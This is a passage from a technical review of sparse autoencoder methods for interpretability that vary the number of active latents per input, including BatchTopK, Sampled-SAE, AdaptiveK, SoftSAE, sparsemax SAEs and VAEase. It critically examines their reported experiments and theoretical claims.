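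### The assumption that larger scores matter more

All these rules rank latents by their scores, which assumes that a latent with a larger value contributes more to the reconstruction. Ayonrinde calls this assumption the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. The informal argument for it is that, when dictionary directions have length one, a latent with a small value can only move the reconstruction a small distance. More exactly, removing a latent with value ε from a code with error vector e changes the squared error by at most 2ε‖e‖ + ε².

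This is only an upper limit, so a small value cannot matter much for squared error, but a large one might not matter much either. A small value may still be important for the model's later computation, as Ayonrinde acknowledges. JumpReLU relies on a weaker version of the assumption because it compares a latent's score only with that latent's own threshold. BatchTopK compares scores across all latents and tokens, so it needs them to be on a common scale.

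Dictionary directions of unequal length would distort that scale, because a latent with a shorter direction needs a larger value to have the same effect and so ranks higher in the batch. Fixing the length of every direction at one, as is usual, removes this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, recommends that researchers report how they normalise the decoder, since this changes the scale of the latents.

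### What normalising the activations changes

The lengths of the activations matter in the same way, and researchers normalise them differently. Lubana and colleagues multiply the whole dataset by one constant, chosen so that the average length is one. This leaves the order of the scores in a batch unchanged, so BatchTopK selects the same latents for each token and θ scales with the data. A JumpReLU SAE would need a new sparsity coefficient, because rescaling changes the squared error but not the number of active latents.

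Ayonrinde instead scales each activation separately to length one, which can change the allocation. In the second version of the two-token example, A has a length of 7.27 and B a length of 1.41. After scaling, A has two coefficients of 0.69 and eight of 0.08, and B has eight of 0.35. The ten highest scores are now A's two large ones and all eight of B's, so A's eight small noise coefficients drop out and the allocation goes back to 2 for A and 8 for B.

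This is because the loss now measures error as a share of each token's squared length. Scaling changes BatchTopK's loss from 0% on A and 100% on B to 5.4% on A and 0% on B. It keeps long activations from taking the shared budget from short ones, which probably matters most at the first position in a text, where activations can be far longer than elsewhere.

Still, scaling each token separately doesn't make the count follow local dimension in general. A token of length one with m equal coefficients has a coefficient of 1/√m in each direction. If the threshold θ is 0.2, a token with 24 such directions gets 24 active latents and a token with 26 gets none. Any fixed threshold has trouble with thinly spread variance, and this is an extreme case. Separate scaling also discards the token's length, which could carry information about how strongly a concept is present.

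### The activation lottery

In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection. They argue that BatchTopK creates an "activation lottery", in which latents with rare but very high values crowd out latents that have moderate values but are active more consistently and may be more informative.

Their remedy, Sampled-SAE, first scores each latent across the whole batch and keeps the K × ℓ highest-scoring latents as a candidate pool. It then applies BatchTopK within that pool. The method is identical to BatchTopK when the pool includes the entire dictionary. When ℓ = 1, the pool has only K latents, and the budget allows an average of K active latents per token. Every latent in the pool is therefore kept wherever its score is positive, and the active latents for every token come from the same K. A small pool thus removes most of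 the freedom that a shared budget was meant to provide.

It is hard to see how a rare latent could crowd out many others on its own, because each place in the budget holds one latent on one token, however large the value. In the paper's experiments, a batch had 4,096 tokens and K was 60, so the budget had 245,760 places. A latent with huge values on four tokens would take four of them. Rare latents could crowd out others only if there were very many of them, and even then each would remove a large error on the token where it was active.

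The scoring rules also do less than the paper suggests. The main one uses the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of a latent's squared scores over the batch. This norm counts against a latent that is active only once or twice, but it doesn't generally favour frequent latents over strong ones. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent with value 10 on half the tokens has a norm of about 453, and one with value 100 on 5% of them has a norm of about 1,431. Oozeer and colleagues use this comparison to explain why the norm favours consistency, but they say the first latent would score higher. A second rule, the squared norm plus a constant, ranks latents in the same order and so selects the same pool, which means the two rules can't count as separate confirmations.

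The experiments used layer 6 of Pythia-160M, 25 million tokens of text and 65,536 latents. The results were mixed:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Sampled-SAE with the ℓ₂ norm |
|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 2.5% | 4.7% (ℓ = 5) |
| Probe accuracy with 1 latent | 67.6% | 74.3% (ℓ = 5) |
| Probe accuracy with 2 latents | 76.2% | 76.1% (ℓ = 5) |
| Probe accuracy with 5 latents | 80.2% | 85.1% (ℓ = 5) |
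| Probe accuracy with 10 latents | 87.6% | 85.6% (ℓ = 5) |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.887 | 0.868 (ℓ = 100) |
| Similarity between training runs | 0.277 | 0.179 |

A probe is a simple classifier that tries to detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a few latents. Sampled-SAE was clearly better with one or five latents, about equal with two, and worse with ten. Oozeer and colleagues chose ℓ from a dozen values by probe accuracy, which gives their method some advantage. They also found less absorption, a fault in which the latent for a general concept fails to activate where a more specific latent does. These benefits matter for some uses, but they came with nearly twice the unexplained variance and less agreement between training runs.

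Sampled-SAEs also had two to three times as many latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens, and Oozeer and colleagues take this as evidence that BatchTopK neglects such latents. Much of the difference follows from the size of the pool. With ℓ = 5, only 300 latents share all the places in a batch, so on average each is active on a fifth of the tokens. In BatchTopK, the whole dictionary shares the same number of places, so the average latent is active on less than 0.1% of tokens.

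Oozeer and colleagues tested directly for the lottery on 10,000 artificial activations generated from 1,024 directions, some frequent and some rare, some strong and some weak. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, while the remedy, Sampled-SAEs, did much worse because of training problems that the researchers had not yet solved. The weak directions were a fifth as strong as the strong ones and accounted for roughly 4% of the variance, so BatchTopK can't have ignored them all. However, with so few samples, an SAE could fit the data without learning the true directions, and the researchers did not check which directions the SAEs had recovered.

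For now, the lottery is a reasonable worry about ranking by size, with little evidence that rare, strong latents are the cause.

### Drift between target and actual counts

BatchTopK meets its target exactly in every training batch, but the threshold that replaces it at inference may not. If the two versions of the two-token example are separate batches, their smallest surviving values are 1 and 0.6, so θ is the average, 0.8. Applied to the same four tokens, this threshold activates ten latents in the first batch and two in the second, an average of 3 per token instead of the target k = 5.

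The smallest surviving value hardly varies between batches of thousands of tokens, so averaging can't cause much drift by itself, but a change in the data can. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) reports target and actual counts of active latents for activations from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. On CLIP's image vectors, BatchTopK overshot every target, averaging 152.8 active latents for a target of 140, for example. On Gemma it undershot, averaging 75.6 for a target of 80.

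Stępień and colleagues trained the CLIP SAEs on CC3M images and evaluated them on ImageNet. If the ImageNet vectors produce slightly higher scores, more of them will pass a threshold set on CC3M. SoftSAE, their own design, predicts a separate count for each input and has no global threshold, but it also overshot, with 149.3 against a target of 140. This suggests that the change of dataset contributed to the drift, though the experiment can't separate it from other causes. Stępień and colleagues also estimate the threshold as a moving average during training, which can lag if the scores are still changing.

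Drift makes comparisons at the same nominal k misleading. The survey of SAEs in language processing recommends matching average sparsity, which makes a considerable difference here. The last column below estimates the variance TopK would explain at BatchTopK's actual count, interpolating linearly between the neighbouring TopK results.

| Data | Target k | BatchTopK, actual count | BatchTopK, variance explained | TopK at the target | TopK at the same actual count |
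|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 61.9 | 86.7% | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| CLIP | 140 | 152.8 | 94.3% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| CLIP | 220 | 235.2 | 97.7% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40 | 38.3 | 85.7% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 75.6 | 88.2% | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 320 | 302.3 | 92.8% | 92.7% | 92.4% |

When BatchTopK and TopK use the same average number of latents, BatchTopK explains 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points more of the variance in every row. The true lead may be slightly smaller, because the TopK curve flattens as k grows and linear interpolation underestimates it. A flexible count helps consistently, but not by much. Before matching, BatchTopK leads by a full percentage point on CLIP at a target of 140, but about 0.7 of that comes from using more latents. On Gemma, it has almost no lead before matching because it used fewer. Someone using a published SAE is better off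 measuring the average count on their own data than relying on the k in its name.

### Whether the variation is incidental

Stępień and colleagues also make a more basic criticism. They accept that the count varies under BatchTopK, but call the variation "largely incidental", because several high scores on a token may reflect redundancy or noise rather than distinct concepts.

Redundancy is possible when the dictionary has two nearly identical latents. Suppose both point along a unit vector d and the activation is 2d. If each score is the coefficient along d, both latents score 2 and both enter the code. The reconstruction is then 4d, and the squared error is 4, the same as if neither had been active. Training discourages such duplicates, but the scores come from a single matrix multiplication, so a latent's score doesn't depend on whether another latent has already covered its direction.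 The noise on token A is an example of the other possibility.

Judging by squared error, though, the variation in counts can't be mostly accidental. If extra latents bring diminishing returns, assigning the counts to tokens at random would make reconstruction worse than giving every token the same number, yet BatchTopK does slightly better than TopK. It also does better than SoftSAE at the same average count. With a target of 320 on Gemma, both averaged about 302 active latents, and BatchTopK explained 92.8% of the variance against SoftSAE's 92.0%. The two designs differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that BatchTopK divides its latents better, but it is no evidence that a separate predictor has improved on ranking by score.

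The criticism is stronger if the count is supposed to measure how many concepts are present or how many dimensions the data have. The selection rule isn't designed to track either, and Stępień and colleagues did not test how closely BatchTopK's counts follow them. A simple first check would be to remove the active latents of high-count tokens one at a time and measure how much the error rises. The rise should be about the latent's squared value if the latent covers a direction of its own, and much smaller if it is redundant.

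## Predicting a number for each token: AdaptiveK and SoftSAE

AdaptiveK and SoftSAE predict how many latents each token should have. In both methods, a separate component takes one activation and outputs a number k, and the SAE keeps the k latents with the highest scores. BatchTopK instead sets the number by comparing scores across the batch. AdaptiveK learns k from a language model's ratings of how complex texts are, and SoftSAE learns it from the reconstruction error. Neither AdaptiveK nor SoftSAE uses an estimate of the local dimension m.

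### From a complexity score to k

Yao, Zhang and Du (2026), in *AdaptiveK*, started with 250,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rated each passage from 0 to 10 on six criteria, which count towards the overall score as follows:

- density of ideas, 25%
- vocabulary, 20%
- sentence structure, 20%
- specialist knowledge required, 15%
- logical structure, 10%
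- reliance on outside context, 10%

The next step is a probe that predicts this score from the activation x of the passage's final token. It is a linear function, c = w·x + b, fitted by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, then turns the predicted score c into a number of latents:

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + exp(−s(c/10 − 0.5)))

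Yao and colleagues set k_min to 20 and k_max to 320. An earlier version of the paper, *AdaptiveK Sparse Autoencoders* (Yao and Du, 2025), gives the steepness s as 0.6 in one appendix and as 6 in another. Only 6 fits that version's examples, in which a predicted score of 3.18 gives k = 95 and a score of 9.19 gives k = 298.

With these settings, a score of 0 gives k = 34 and a score of 10 gives k = 306. The paper's text nevertheless reports that the number of active latents on Pythia-160M rose from 103 for simple passages to 394 for complex ones. The bar chart for the same passages shows 103 and 91 active latents on the two simplest, 194 and 159 on two of medium complexity, and 294 and 269 on the two most complex, so the 394 is almost certainly a misprint for 294.

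Training has three phases:

1. Fit the probe to the complexity scores.
2. Freeze the probe and train the SAE, using the probe's k for each activation. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a small L1 penalty and a term that revives unused latents.
3. Train both together, adding the probe's own error to the loss and a penalty for moving away from the weights it learned in the first phase.

As the formulas stand, the reconstruction error can't influence the probe, even though the last penalty is meant to stop that error from distorting it. TopK needs a whole number, so a slight change in c usually leaves the same latents active and the error unchanged, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Training therefore adapts the SAE to the k set by the probe, but doesn't adjust the probe based on whether a passage needed more latents or fewer.

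### How well the probe predicts complexity

The probe predicts GPT-4.1-mini's ratings fairly well. On 10,000 test passages, the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.76 for Pythia-70M, 0.81 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. On Pythia-70M, a small neural network did only slightly better than the linear probe, with a typical error of 1.37 points compared with 1.41. A linear function can therefore recover most of the information in the activation about the rating.

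These errors have a large effect on k. Near the middle of the scale, a one-point change in score changes k by 45, so the typical error of 1.23 points on Gemma 2 2B moves k by about 55. Passages that GPT-4.1-mini rated between 4 and 6 got 178 latents on average, and those rated between 6 and 8 got 228, a difference of only 50. The probe also pulls the scores of extreme passages towards the average, as regression usually does when its predictions are imperfect. The two simplest passages in the bar chart were rated 0 but got 91 and 103 active latents, which requires predicted scores of at least 3.

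High accuracy here means only that the probe agrees with the ratings. Yao and colleagues also plot k against the ratings, find a roughly linear relationship, and take it as support for giving complex texts more latents. But the formula makes k rise with the predicted score, so the plot would look much the same if complex texts needed no more latents than simple ones. One could test this directly by using an SAE with an adjustable k to find the smallest k that reconstructs each passage to a given accuracy, then comparing that k with the passage's rating.

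### Gains after 122 training steps

AdaptiveK had a lower reconstruction error than seven other SAE designs, including ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, at the same average number of active latents. The paper's comparisons covered eight language models, from Pythia-70M to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. AdaptiveK also did well on several tests of feature quality. In one, researchers change a single fact about an entity, such as the country Paris is in, and check whether related facts stay the same. On this test, AdaptiveK scored 0.62 for Gemma 2 2B, well above TopK with a similar number of active latents.

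All of these SAEs had very little training. Yao and Du used only the final token's activation from each passage, which gave them 250,000 activations. In batches of 2,048, that is 122 steps, and the third phase took up only about the last 12. By comparison, Stępień and colleagues trained their Gemma 2 2B SAEs for 146,484 steps.

The effect on reconstruction seems to be large. On Gemma 2 2B, AdaptiveK's explained variance is reported as 74% in some tables and 80% in another, with an average of 214 active latents. In a study by Stępień and colleagues, a TopK SAE with the same dictionary size explained 83% with 20 active latents. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different text and final tokens may differ from others. But AdaptiveK used more than ten times as many active latents, which should have more than made up for such differences.

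Training the baselines on the same 250,000 activations doesn't make the comparison fair, because after so few steps the ranking may mostly reflect how fast each design learns. AdaptiveK's learning rate rose to 0.001 in 15 steps. Stępień and colleagues raised theirs to 0.0003 over 1,000 steps, which is reasonable for a long run but would leave an SAE almost untrained after 122 steps. Unless the baselines also had settings suited to a very short run, AdaptiveK's lead could have nothing to do with its varying k.

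Yao and Du attribute the small dataset to the cost of having GPT-4.1-mini rate the passages. But only the probe needs ratings, so, as they point out, one could rate a subset of the text, fit the probe to it, and then train the SAE on any number of activations.

The AdaptiveK paper also argues that its method saves time because a single run replaces a search over values of k. It reports 11,084 minutes for AdaptiveK on Gemma 2 2B and 13,955 for one TopK SAE, so six TopK SAEs would take more than seven times as long as AdaptiveK. But 122 SAE updates take very little time, so most of those minutes must have been spent running the language model to collect activations. All the activations take up about 2.3 gigabytes, so they could be saved once and reused for all six SAEs.

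AdaptiveK still requires someone to choose a sparsity level, weighing fewer active latents against better reconstruction. Raising k_max from 320 to 640 increased the average k from 214 to 415 and the variance explained from 74.3% to 78.9%.

### Whether varying k helped

The most useful evidence comes from an experiment that Yao and Du present as a robustness check. They varied only the steepness s, using Gemma 2 2B. Nearly every passage gets the same k when s is low, but k varies widely across passages when s is high.

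| Steepness s | Range of k | Average k | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 143–225 | 188 | 73.8% |
| 4 | 118–267 | 203 | 74.1% |
| 6 | 96–291 | 214 | 74.3% |
| 8 | 80–304 | 222 | 74.3% |
| 12 | 58–315 | 232 | 74.2% |

The experiment gives no sign that the ratings identify the passages that need more latents. If complex passages needed many more latents, spreading k more widely should have improved the reconstruction. Raising s from 2 to 12 gained only 0.4 percentage points, even though it also added 44 latents to the average. Raising k_max increased the average from 214 to 313 and gained 2.5 points, or about 1.1 points for every 44 latents. At an equal average, the wider spread therefore seems to have made the reconstruction slightly worse, though differences this small could come from chance variation between runs.

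### One score for every token in a passage

AdaptiveK's k describes a whole passage, while local dimension can differ between neighbouring tokens. Training passages are cut off at a token limit, so the final token may be a comma in one and part of a chemical name in another. The rating doesn't depend on which token comes last, so if the probe responds to that token's identity, its error increases, unless the token happens to indicate the kind of text. The regression will tend to suppress this response. The probe should therefore give similar values of k when applied to every token of a text.

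In an appendix, Yao and Du apply an AdaptiveK SAE for Gemma 2 9B to tokens at six positions. The average k was 267 at position 10, 282 at position 100 and 290 at position 1,000, and the SAE explained between 79% and 83% of the variance. This shows that the SAE works on tokens in the middle of a passage. But averages by position don't show how much k differs between tokens at the same position, and the appendix has no fixed-k SAE for comparison, so we can't tell whether varying k helps with individual tokens.

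The BOS token would be an easy test case. It needs one latent, and AdaptiveK can't set k below k_min, which is 20.

### Learning k from the reconstruction error

SoftSAE replaces the ratings with a network that the reconstruction error can train. For an activation x, it computes

k̂ = k_max · σ(MLP(x))

where MLP is a neural network with one hidden layer, and σ is a sigmoid that keeps the result between 0 and k_max. Stępień and colleagues set k_max to twice the target average k, so with a target of 40 no token can have more than 80 active latents. The network is small only in the sense of being shallow. Its hidden layer is as wide as the SAE's dictionary, so on Gemma 2 2B it has about 38 million weights in its first layer alone, as many as the SAE's encoder.

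The predictor's first layer starts as a copy of the encoder, so at the start of training the network predicts k̂ from the same kind of scores that the SAE uses to choose its latents. The predictor also learns from the reconstruction error. Because of this initialization and training, it is only partly separate from the reconstruction, although Stępień and colleagues present the separation as an advantage over a global threshold.

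SoftSAE uses a soft version of TopK during training so that gradients from the error can reach the predictor. Each latent gets a weight pᵢ between 0 and 1, the weights sum to k̂, and the code is pᵢzᵢ instead of zᵢ. One way to set the weights is to pass the gap between each score and a common cutoff through an S-shaped curve, adjusting the cutoff until the weights sum to k̂. A temperature α controls how sharp the curve is.

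Suppose three latents have scores of 3, 2 and 1, and k̂ is 1.5. With a curve based on the Laplace distribution and α = 1, the weights are about 0.82, 0.50 and 0.18, which gives the code (2.45, 1.00, 0.18). If k̂ rises slightly, the cutoff falls, all three weights rise and the error changes smoothly, so gradient descent can raise k̂ when that would reduce the error. With α = 0.1, the weights are almost exactly 1, 0.5 and 0, which is closer to either keeping or dropping each latent.

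### A budget for the average

Reconstruction error alone would push k̂ up to its maximum on nearly every input. SoftSAE therefore adds a penalty on the average of k̂:

penalty = (λ/β) ln(1 + exp(β(average k̂ − k)))

This function, called softplus, is close to zero when the average is well below the target k, and rises in a nearly straight line above it. With the settings that Stępień and colleagues used, λ = 1 and β = 5, its slope is 0.007 when the average is one latent below the target, 0.5 at the target and 0.993 when it is one above. They chose softplus over a simpler penalty that is zero up to the target and then rises at a constant rate, because the slope of softplus doesn't jump at the target, where the SAE is supposed to operate. They also found that SAEs trained without this small safety margin tended to activate too many latents after training.

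The penalty depends only on the average, so an extra latent raises it by the same amount for every input in a batch. The penalty therefore favors the same allocation as BatchTopK, and k̂ should track the local dimension no better than BatchTopK's count does.

### Hiding information in tiny weights

Soft weights let an SAE use far more latents than the budget permits, because the weights must add up to k̂ but any number of latents can share that total. Stępień and colleagues observed that when α is close to zero, SAEs could store information in latents with extremely small but nonzero weights.

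For example, suppose k̂ is 10 and 1,000 latents have nearly equal scores of about 200. Each gets a weight of 0.01, so the weights add up to 10. But each latent contributes 0.01 × 200 = 2 to the reconstruction, so the decoder can combine 1,000 directions while the penalty is for only 10. The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so the encoder can offset the small weights by raising all the scores together. Longer dictionary directions would also offset the small weights if their lengths were free to grow.

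A reconstruction like this fails when hard TopK keeps ten latents and removes the other 990. SoftSAE therefore trains with hard TopK for the last 6,000 of 40,000 steps on CLIP and the last 10,000 steps on Gemma. During these steps, it freezes the predictor and rounds k̂ to a whole number. The dictionary and encoder can still adjust to hard TopK, but the predictor keeps any values of k̂ it learned while some information was hidden.

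### Results on CLIP and Gemma

SoftSAE reconstructs activations about as well as the other designs, but no better. The table again uses interpolation to compare the designs at equal counts, which here are SoftSAE's actual averages.

| Data | Target k | SoftSAE, actual count | SoftSAE, variance explained | TopK at the same count | BatchTopK at the same count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 62.6 | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
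| CLIP | 100 | 104.2 | 90.6% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| CLIP | 140 | 149.3 | 93.5% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| CLIP | 180 | 187.2 | 95.4% | 95.8% | 95.9% |
| CLIP | 220 | 223.5 | 96.8% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40 | 36.7 | 84.6% | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 74.4 | 87.4% | 87.8% | 88.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 160 | 152.7 | 89.1% | 90.2% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 320 | 302.4 | 92.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |

Stępień and colleagues describe SoftSAE as slightly better than BatchTopK on CLIP, but in their results it does worse once the counts match. It also trails TopK in every row, by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. A well-chosen k for each input should do better than a fixed one, so either the predictor gives poor values of k or the soft training leaves the SAE with a worse dictionary or encoder. Shuffling a trained SoftSAE's values of k̂ between inputs could separate these explanations. If the error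 barely changed, the predicted values would be contributing little.

The scores for feature quality are mixed. The next table covers three tests on Gemma 2 2B and includes Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct each activation from smaller portions of the dictionary as well as from the whole. Spurious correlation removal measures whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant concept, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Targeted perturbation measures whether deleting the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class without affecting the others. Lower scores are better for absorption, and higher scores are better for the other two tests.

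| Test | Target k | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SoftSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 20 | 0.255 | 0.317 | 0.105 | 0.299 |
| Absorption | 80 | 0.159 | 0.116 | 0.015 | 0.093 |
| Absorption | 320 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 20 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.178 | 0.107 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 80 | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.203 | 0.100 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 320 | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.210 | 0.178 |
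| Targeted perturbation | 20 | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Targeted perturbation | 80 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.065 | 0.017 |
| Targeted perturbation | 320 | 0.174 | 0.062 | 0.178 | 0.250 |

SoftSAE has less absorption than BatchTopK at every target and does best overall at 320. At smaller targets, Matryoshka SAEs are clearly ahead on all three tests. It is unclear whether SoftSAE's advantages come from a varying k. During soft training, latents just below the cutoff still receive some training signal, which they would not receive with hard TopK. This could change the features even if k̂ were the same for every input.

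Training on Gemma took about 6 hours with SoftSAE and 2.5 hours with the other designs. On CLIP, where the dictionary was much smaller, it took 2 hours with SoftSAE and 1.5 with the others. Stępień and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to the soft TopK step and expect it to be a bottleneck for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents.

### What raises k̂ on images

The images with the lowest k̂ mostly show one object against a plain background, and many are photographs of birds. The images with the highest k̂ usually contain text or several objects. For language, Stępień and colleagues say that k̂ rises with the amount of context and knowledge needed to understand a sentence. These are impressions from selected examples, but the contrast between the two groups of images is clear.

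They then removed some of the content from images with a high k̂. Covering objects with black rectangles lowered k̂, but blurring the objects or filling the space with matching background lowered it more. In images that already had dark borders, extending the borders inwards also lowered k̂ more than adding rectangles did. Stępień and colleagues think this is probably because the predictor partly treats sharp artificial edges as information.

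This is sensible behaviour for a predictor that learns from reconstruction error. A photograph with a black rectangle over it is unusual, and CLIP may represent the rectangle as something in the scene, which the SAE has to reconstruct. But local dimension depends on how nearby images vary, and the test changes only the content of a single image. Photographs of single birds on plain backgrounds could differ in species, pose, colour and lighting, so their local dimension need not be low just because a few latents reconstruct each one well.

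### Sparsemax as an alternative to a predictor

A third method, from *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lets k vary without predicting it in advance. It scores each latent by comparing the activation with a learned concept vector, much as attention compares tokens. It then applies sparsemax, the projection that SpaDE uses, so the number of active latents depends on how close together the highest scores are.

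The loss contains only the reconstruction error, so there is no target k to set. On ImageNet, the SAE settled at an average of 24 active latents. Wang and colleagues suggest using this number to choose k for other designs. They retrained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 24 instead of 32, and tested them by classifying photographs of food from reconstructions that used only the 1, 5, 10 or 50 most relevant latents, or all of them. BatchTopK improved in all five tests, but TopK improved in three and got worse in two, falling from 55.0% to 47.7% when it used all latents. The experiment compared only two values of k, so it can't show that 24 is the best choice.

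On GPT-2 Small, the sparsemax SAE had a much lower error than the alternatives, for example 0.5% of the squared length of the activations against 1.4% for TopK with 3,072 latents. However, TopK used 32 active latents per token, while the sparsemax SAE's number varied by token, so their averages may have differed. Each time the dictionary doubles in size, TopK's error changes sharply, from 1.4% to 5.9%, then to 1.0% and then to 5.5%. The sparsemax SAE's error rises and falls in the same way, so something other than the choice of latents must have affected these runs.

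Wang and colleagues say the count follows the complexity of the input. As with SpaDE, it also depends on the scale of the scores.

### Complexity as a stand-in for local dimension

Stępień and colleagues describe SoftSAE as matching the number of active latents to the data's local intrinsic dimension. They cite LIDL, a method for estimating that dimension which two of them helped develop, but they don't report using it or any other estimator on the activations, so the link between k̂ and m remains an assumption. AdaptiveK instead bases its argument on complexity, which it measures only through GPT-4.1-mini's ratings.

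The ratings may even be negatively correlated with intrinsic dimension. The scoring instructions assign higher scores for technical terms, passive sentences and specialist knowledge, which are common in scientific writing. One passage of theoretical physics received a score of 9.1 and a k of 298, while a discussion of a novel received 5.2 and 187. Pedashenko and colleagues, however, found that scientific texts had the lowest intrinsic dimension and fiction some of the highest. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, SAE latents that were more active on formal academic prose had correlations of roughly −0.3 to −0.4 with a text's intrinsic dimension, while latents linked to a personal or conversational style had positive correlations of similar strength.

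Other parts of the scoring instructions assign higher scores for properties that go with higher dimension, such as varied vocabulary. "Complexity" thus combines properties that raise the dimension with others that lower it. Pedashenko and colleagues warn against using intrinsic dimension as a general measure of difficulty. Even compressibility, a measure of complexity that ignores meaning, correlated only modestly with dimension, at a little above 0.3.

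This conflict doesn't prove that AdaptiveK gives scientific text too many latents. Pedashenko and colleagues measured whole texts at the last layer, while AdaptiveK sets k for a single activation, usually from an earlier layer. A physics passage could also involve many concepts that stay the same from token to token, such as the field, the notation and the formal style, which could justify a high k without raising the dimension.

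AdaptiveK's values of k also seem too large to equal the local dimension. For scores between 0 and 10, the lowest possible k is 34, while one study found a peak dimension of about 20 in the middle layers of six models. At best, then, k could be proportional to the local dimension. One could check this without any new training by estimating the dimension around each activation with Ruppik and colleagues' method and seeing whether activations with a higher estimate also get a higher k.

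## Counts set by the fit itself: variational and matching pursuit autoencoders

Some autoencoders determine the number of active latents by fitting each activation, without a target k or a component that predicts one. For one of these, VAEase, there is a proof that this number equals the local dimension m, but the proof doesn't cover the linear decoders of interpretability SAEs. Matching pursuit can add latents until the error is small enough, but the published versions for real activations took the same number of steps on every token. Top-AFA matches the norm of the code to the norm of the activation, and ends up with about 2,000 active latents.

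### Noise in a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds random noise to its code. For each latent, the encoder outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and the decoder receives zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ, where εᵢ is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian. Training minimises the average of

d log γ + ‖x − x̂‖²/γ + Σᵢ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²)

Here d is the number of entries in the activation, and γ is the decoder variance, a learned number that settles at the average squared error per entry. The last term penalizes the information that the latents carry. A latent that is pure noise, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adds nothing to this penalty, while one that carries a precise value needs a small σᵢ and adds about log(1/σᵢ²).

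Unused latents therefore fill with noise, which the decoder has to keep out of the reconstruction. With a linear decoder, each latent's noise adds σᵢ²‖dᵢ‖² to the squared error. When σᵢ is 1, the only way to remove this error is to shrink the direction dᵢ to zero. All inputs share the same dictionary, so this turns the latent off for every input. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why VAEs tend to use one fixed set of latents.

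Their own design, VAEase, makes one change. Before decoding, it multiplies each latent by one minus its standard deviation:

z̃ᵢ = (1 − σᵢ)zᵢ

The noise now adds σᵢ²(1 − σᵢ)²‖dᵢ‖² to the error, and this term is zero at both σᵢ = 0 and σᵢ = 1. A latent can therefore transmit its value for one activation and switch off for the next without changing the length of its dictionary direction.

### The theorem

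Theorem 4.5 of the VAEase paper concerns data spread over several manifolds M₁, …, Mₙ with dimensions m₁, …, mₙ. It states that, at a global minimum of the loss and as γ goes to zero, the reconstruction error goes to zero and

L0(x) = mᵢ for almost every x on Mᵢ

A latent counts as active here if its σᵢ² shrinks in proportion to γ. The inactive ones have σᵢ² close to 1.

Each active latent adds about log(1/γ) to the penalty, while the first term of the loss equals −d log(1/γ). With an average of K active latents, the two add up to about −(d − K) log(1/γ), so fewer active latents mean a lower loss. But if K is too small for the decoder to reproduce the data, the error stays above zero, and dividing it by a small γ makes the loss very large. The loss is therefore lowest with the smallest number of latents that allows perfect reconstruction, which is mᵢ for a flexible enough decoder.

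In effect, VAEase penalizes each active latent, much like JumpReLU, but the penalty shrinks relative to squared error as the fit improves. The penalty per active latent is equivalent to a squared error of about 0.046 at γ = 0.01 and 0.0009 at γ = 0.0001. The theorem describes the limit where this equivalent error reaches zero, so that using a latent reduces the loss even for a direction with very little variance.

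The assumptions are:

- The data lie exactly on a finite number of manifolds, at most one of which is a single point.
- Each manifold has a smooth, invertible map to flat space of the same dimension.
- The dimensions of all the manifolds add up to no more than the number of latents.
- The decoder and the encoder's means are Lipschitz functions, meaning that their outputs change at a limited rate.
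- The loss is at its global minimum.

The result implies that at most one manifold can be a single point. Such a point has no active latents, so the decoder receives only zeros and can produce only one output. BOS activations could be that point.

The second assumption excludes circles and spheres, since any continuous map from a circle to a line sends at least two points to the same place. The third is hard to meet when concepts combine. In the artificial data of Bhalla and colleagues, each activation combined four of 48 manifolds. If every combination counts as a separate manifold, there are 194,580 of them with an average dimension of 6.5, and the theorem would require about 1.3 million latents. An autoencoder that reused latents across combinations would need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

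### Linear decoders and training

For interpretability, the theorem's most important omission is that it doesn't cover linear decoders. The proof gives each manifold its own block of latents, and the decoder applies a separate, generally nonlinear map to each block. It also assumes that every manifold passes through the origin, so that a block contributes nothing when it is off. A linear decoder can need more than m latents for a region that is curved or doesn't pass through c. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a VAEase model with one dictionary direction per latent would have m active latents.

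The first theorem also does not show that training finds the global minimum. A second theorem offers some reassurance by comparing VAEase with a penalised SAE when the decoder's directions are perpendicular and known. For a single data point, the VAEase loss has one minimum, apart from changes of sign, whereas the SAE loss can have 2ᵈ minima. In practice, however, an SAE has to learn its directions from millions of points at once.

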